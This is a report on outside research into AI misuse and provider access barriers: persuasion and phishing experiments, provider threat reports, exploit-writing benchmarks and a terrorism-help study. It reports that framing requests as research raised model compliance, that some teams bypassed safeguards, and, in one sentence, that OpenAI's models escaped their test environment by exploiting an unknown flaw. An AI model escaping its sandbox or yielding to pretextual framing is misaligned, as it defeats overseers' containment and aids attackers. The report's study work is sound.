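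A later preregistered survey experiment, described by Stanford HAI (2024), used a better comparison. Researchers took six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics, and measured how persuasive Americans found each kind. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda.

When the security company WithSecure took an interest in late 2022, its researchers no longer needed a place in an academic programme to use GPT-3. For *Creatively malicious prompt engineering*, Patel and Sattler (2023) used an online word processor with GPT-3 built in. Patel told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.25.23* (2023) that he had gained access to GPT-3 only about a month before ChatGPT came out. The two researchers tried seven uses, including phishing, harassment, fake news and imitating a particular person's style. GPT-3 wrote a believable chain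 of business emails leading up to a request for a confidential document, and a message in which a chief executive asks for an urgent bank transfer.

Patel and Sattler printed their prompts and the replies, but gave no success rates and sent nothing to real targets. They left out forged sender addresses, malicious attachments and exploit code, so they tested only the written part of a phishing attack. They got access easily, but it limited what they could conclude. The word processor had looser filters than ChatGPT, and they warned that the same experiments might give different results once the filters changed.

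### What OpenAI saw in its logs

All of these researchers could show what GPT-3 would write for someone with bad intentions, but they could not see whether anyone was asking it to. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes other than propaganda. The company had built its detection around the risks it expected, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

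OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long articles by hand. A pilot study later showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

Outsiders could not have discovered this. An advertisement for a fake cure does not show whether a model wrote it, or which one. The provider has records of the request, the answer and the account. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts, describes its own task as "inherently speculative". Providers' usage records could have replaced some of that speculation with counts.

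A provider's counts have their own bias, because they include only the misuse it detects. Suppose 100 propagandists and 1,000 spammers use a model, and the provider catches half of the propagandists but only 5% of the spammers because it is looking mainly for propaganda. It would record 50 of each, although there were ten times as many spammers. This bias does not much weaken OpenAI's main finding, because the company's detection favoured the misuse it expected and still found plenty of other kinds. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the hundreds of cases or an estimate of how many it had missed, but it said it was looking into sharing such statistics that year.

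### What threat reports leave out

The larger providers now publish threat reports about groups they have caught and banned. OpenAI counted more than 40 such groups between February 2024 and October 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. But the attackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes invented findings.

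These reports contain details that no outside experiment could supply, including how real attackers divide the work between themselves and a model, but they are almost impossible to check. Anthropic did not name the targets of the spying campaign or publish the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same group. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80 to 90% figure or judge how much the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Because providers choose which cases to report, a reader cannot tell whether misuse is rising or the provider is getting better at finding it. Publishing a dramatic case also makes the model look powerful and its provider look vigilant, while a provider has little reason to publish a case it handled badly.

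Outsiders have started to keep their own records. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) mentions a tracker with more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Other people can check these cases, but the tracker leaves out any that never became public, and it does not show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

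### The answer to Fernick's question about exploits

Fernick asked in 2021 whether language models could write exploits, and proposed a standard set of tests to find out. Fang and colleagues' 2024 experiment first showed that they could, for a small set of known flaws. In May 2026, two much harder tests appeared within weeks of each other.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws that developers have since repaired. They come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw. It then has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret string. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The next best model succeeded on 54, and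 none of the others on more than 15.

These trials ran with standard software defences switched off. When the team switched them on and repeated the successful attacks, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. On the other hand, 898 is too large a denominator, because some of the flaws cannot lead to this kind of attack. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that probably 60 to 70% of the 898 could. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws with the defences off.

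*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8 with the defences on. It divided an attack into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and used a program to check each one, so that it recorded partial progress as well as complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on 18 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 completed one when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. By September, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100%.

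So models can write exploits for known flaws, even in some of the best-defended software. Fernick also asked about zero-days, and models can exploit those too. OpenAI's models found and used an unknown flaw when they escaped their test environment in July. It is less clear how much each new model adds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing, so Epoch AI had to rely on looser evidence to judge how well the model finds flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies the model. But those companies also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the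 search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

#### Who ran the trials

University researchers designed both of the new benchmarks, but they did not run all of the tests.

| Result | Who ran the trials | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
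| Mythos Preview on ExploitGym | Anthropic | Scores and method |
| GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues, through OpenAI's vetted access programme | Scores and method |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Anthropic, with Lee and Brumley checking the transcripts | Scores and a few case studies |
| Five public models from other companies on ExploitBench | Lee and Brumley | Full transcripts |
| Mythos Preview in simulated network attacks | The UK AI Security Institute | Published summaries and charts |

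The government institute's result matters because the institute does not sell the model, although the result still depended on Anthropic's permission. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* quotes the institute as reporting that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

Small disagreements between the accounts show why it matters who runs a test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report by Anthropic staff, state that every model on ExploitGym received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Its results were also judged differently. An attack counted only if it used the intended flaw. For most models, two AI judges decided this, and a human settled the cases where they disagreed. For the trials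 Anthropic ran, Claude was the only judge. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used some other flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Neither problem could explain the gap between 157 and the 15 successes of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also ran. The lead over GPT-5.5 is only 37, and the effect of the extra instructions on that lead is unknown.

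Outsiders without special access would have seen very different results. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had taken any action. Yet Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through the general API, and it triggered 27 of their 41 flaws. Neither team set out to explain why their results differed, but they used different prompts and software, and such details may heavily affect what an outsider can learn about a model.

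Money is also a barrier. An attempt by Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws came to about $25,000.

### An outside test of help for terrorists

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published a study it had funded itself. The group put questions based on real terrorist activity to 27 models and graded almost 2,500 answers. It reports that about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers began with a refusal but then supplied the information, so a program that only looks for refusals could have counted them as safe.

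Each test was deliberately simple, a single question in English with no attempt to get round a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the group's list. More persistent users would probably get more help. Overall, 43% of responses were not full refusals. That figure includes two open-weight models whose safety training someone had removed, and which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving those two out would lower the figure only to about 39%.

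The benchmark is less informative about hosted models than its size suggests, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Each model also gave only about 90 answers. A model that helped in a third of them would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were among the safest, and the group concluded that safety did not divide neatly between open and closed models.

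The most useful result for the debate over access is that compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same request as research. A user's stated purpose evidently affects whether models comply. Since anyone can claim to be doing research, this strengthens the case for checking researchers' identities in advance.

Other outsiders have run similar tests. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* describes one by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Claude refused to help in 68% of its responses, and Snapchat's chatbot refused in 54%. In both studies, testers requested material that providers forbid, and the published results named the companies.

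### Do the barriers suppress research?

The evidence that these barriers have hindered research on misuse comes mostly from people who faced them. Fernick blamed legal, logistical and ethical barriers for the lack of working demonstrations, but described no experiment that NCC Group had planned and dropped. Bucknall and Trager's interviews are stronger evidence, since one academic recalled a laboratory moving to other projects to avoid the limits on access. *MasterKey* cut back its tests of Baidu's chatbot because of account suspensions. Suspensions at other companies and this year's complaints about lost approval show that such interruptions still happen.

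Some changes of plan are harder to attribute to the barriers. Carlini's team attacked GPT-2 instead of a hosted model partly to protect the people in the training data, and a safe harbour would not have removed that concern. Patel and Sattler left out exploit writing but did not give OpenAI's rules as the reason. Researchers also choose open-weight models because they are cheap and do not change from month to month. Blaming the barriers for every such decision would exaggerate their effect.

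The long wait for an answer to Fernick's question is not good evidence of suppression either, because the main reason nobody demonstrated a capable model in 2021 was probably that none existed. In Fang's 2024 tests, GPT-3.5 exploited none of the 15 flaws, so a researcher with complete freedom in 2021 would probably have found that GPT-3 could not exploit such flaws. That finding would still have been useful as a baseline for measuring how fast the ability grew.

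The barriers have not stopped the study of misuse, and the large published literature is evidence against the claim that they have suppressed it. Wang and colleagues list 11 earlier benchmarks of AI in computer security, four of which include exploit writing. Happe and Cito found 54 papers on autonomous attack agents alone, some by teams that had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards. OpenAI offered subsidised credits to people studying misuse, and it and Anthropic both helped with ExploitGym.

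However, a count of published papers leaves out abandoned studies, so it can grow even when the share of studies lost to access barriers stays the same. Suppose 100 teams plan a misuse study one year and 40 give up because of access, leaving 60 papers. Three years later, 500 teams plan studies and 200 give up for the same reason. The number of papers has risen fivefold to 300, but 40% of planned studies are still lost.

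Outsiders have produced many studies of what models can write but very few of how people actually misuse them, which requires logs to study. The total number of studies hides this imbalance. Outsiders have studied the hardest questions about models' abilities with the providers' help, but that help is limited evidence of openness. ExploitGym found that Anthropic had a very capable model and that OpenAI's filters stopped every attack, and neither company had much reason to object to these findings. A provider would show more openness by giving the same help to a team that expected to find the provider's safeguards inadequate.

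The evidence supports only the modest claim that barriers have changed, delayed or ended some projects and have left outsiders dependent on providers for certain kinds of knowledge. It does not show how many projects were affected, or whether the loss is large compared with the work that lack of money and time prevents.

### Counting studies that never began

An abandoned study usually leaves no trace. A student who reads the usage policy and decides that an idea is too risky may choose another topic without telling anyone. Surveys can reach some of these people, but those with a grievance are more likely to reply, and after several years few will remember exactly why they dropped an idea. Other researchers never think of such studies because they have already learned which subjects are difficult.

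A sound measurement would therefore start with researchers' plans. They could record their ideas privately before looking into access, and an independent group could check two years later which ones they had finished, changed or dropped. The group would also need to follow similar plans for open-weight models, because teams drop studies for other reasons too, such as a failed grant application or a student leaving for a job. If teams dropped 40% of the hosted-model studies and 30% of the others, the difference of ten percentage points would be a rough estimate of the share of hosted-model studies lost to the barriers.

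A lottery for places in research programmes would show the effect of the barriers more clearly. When a provider has more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them at random and compare what the accepted and rejected teams publish. The trial would need about 170 teams in each group to reliably detect a rise in the share of studies completed from 50% to 65%. That is a lot for one company, but several could pool their applicants. Random selection would also stop a provider from choosing only researchers it is friendly with.

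Comparing research before and after a rule change is an easier but weaker test. OpenAI extended its legal promise to research on model safety in January 2024, and Google made no such promise at the time. If the threat of lawsuits had been deterring researchers, independent tests of OpenAI's models should have increased faster afterwards than tests of Google's. OpenAI's models might also have attracted more attention for other reasons, so the comparison would need to cover several years before the change.

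Providers could publish some of the missing figures now, such as how many people applied for access to study misuse, how many applicants they refused, and how many suspensions they reversed after learning that the user was a researcher. They could also let outside reviewers examine a random sample of misuse cases in confidence, including cases the provider chose not to publicise. That would show whether the cases in the threat reports are typical, without giving every researcher access to customers' conversations.

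Any of these measurements would have to distinguish studies that were never done from those that moved to a different model. A team that switches to an open-weight model may still answer a question about a general method of attack, but it can't answer one about a particular company's filter, even if it publishes on time.
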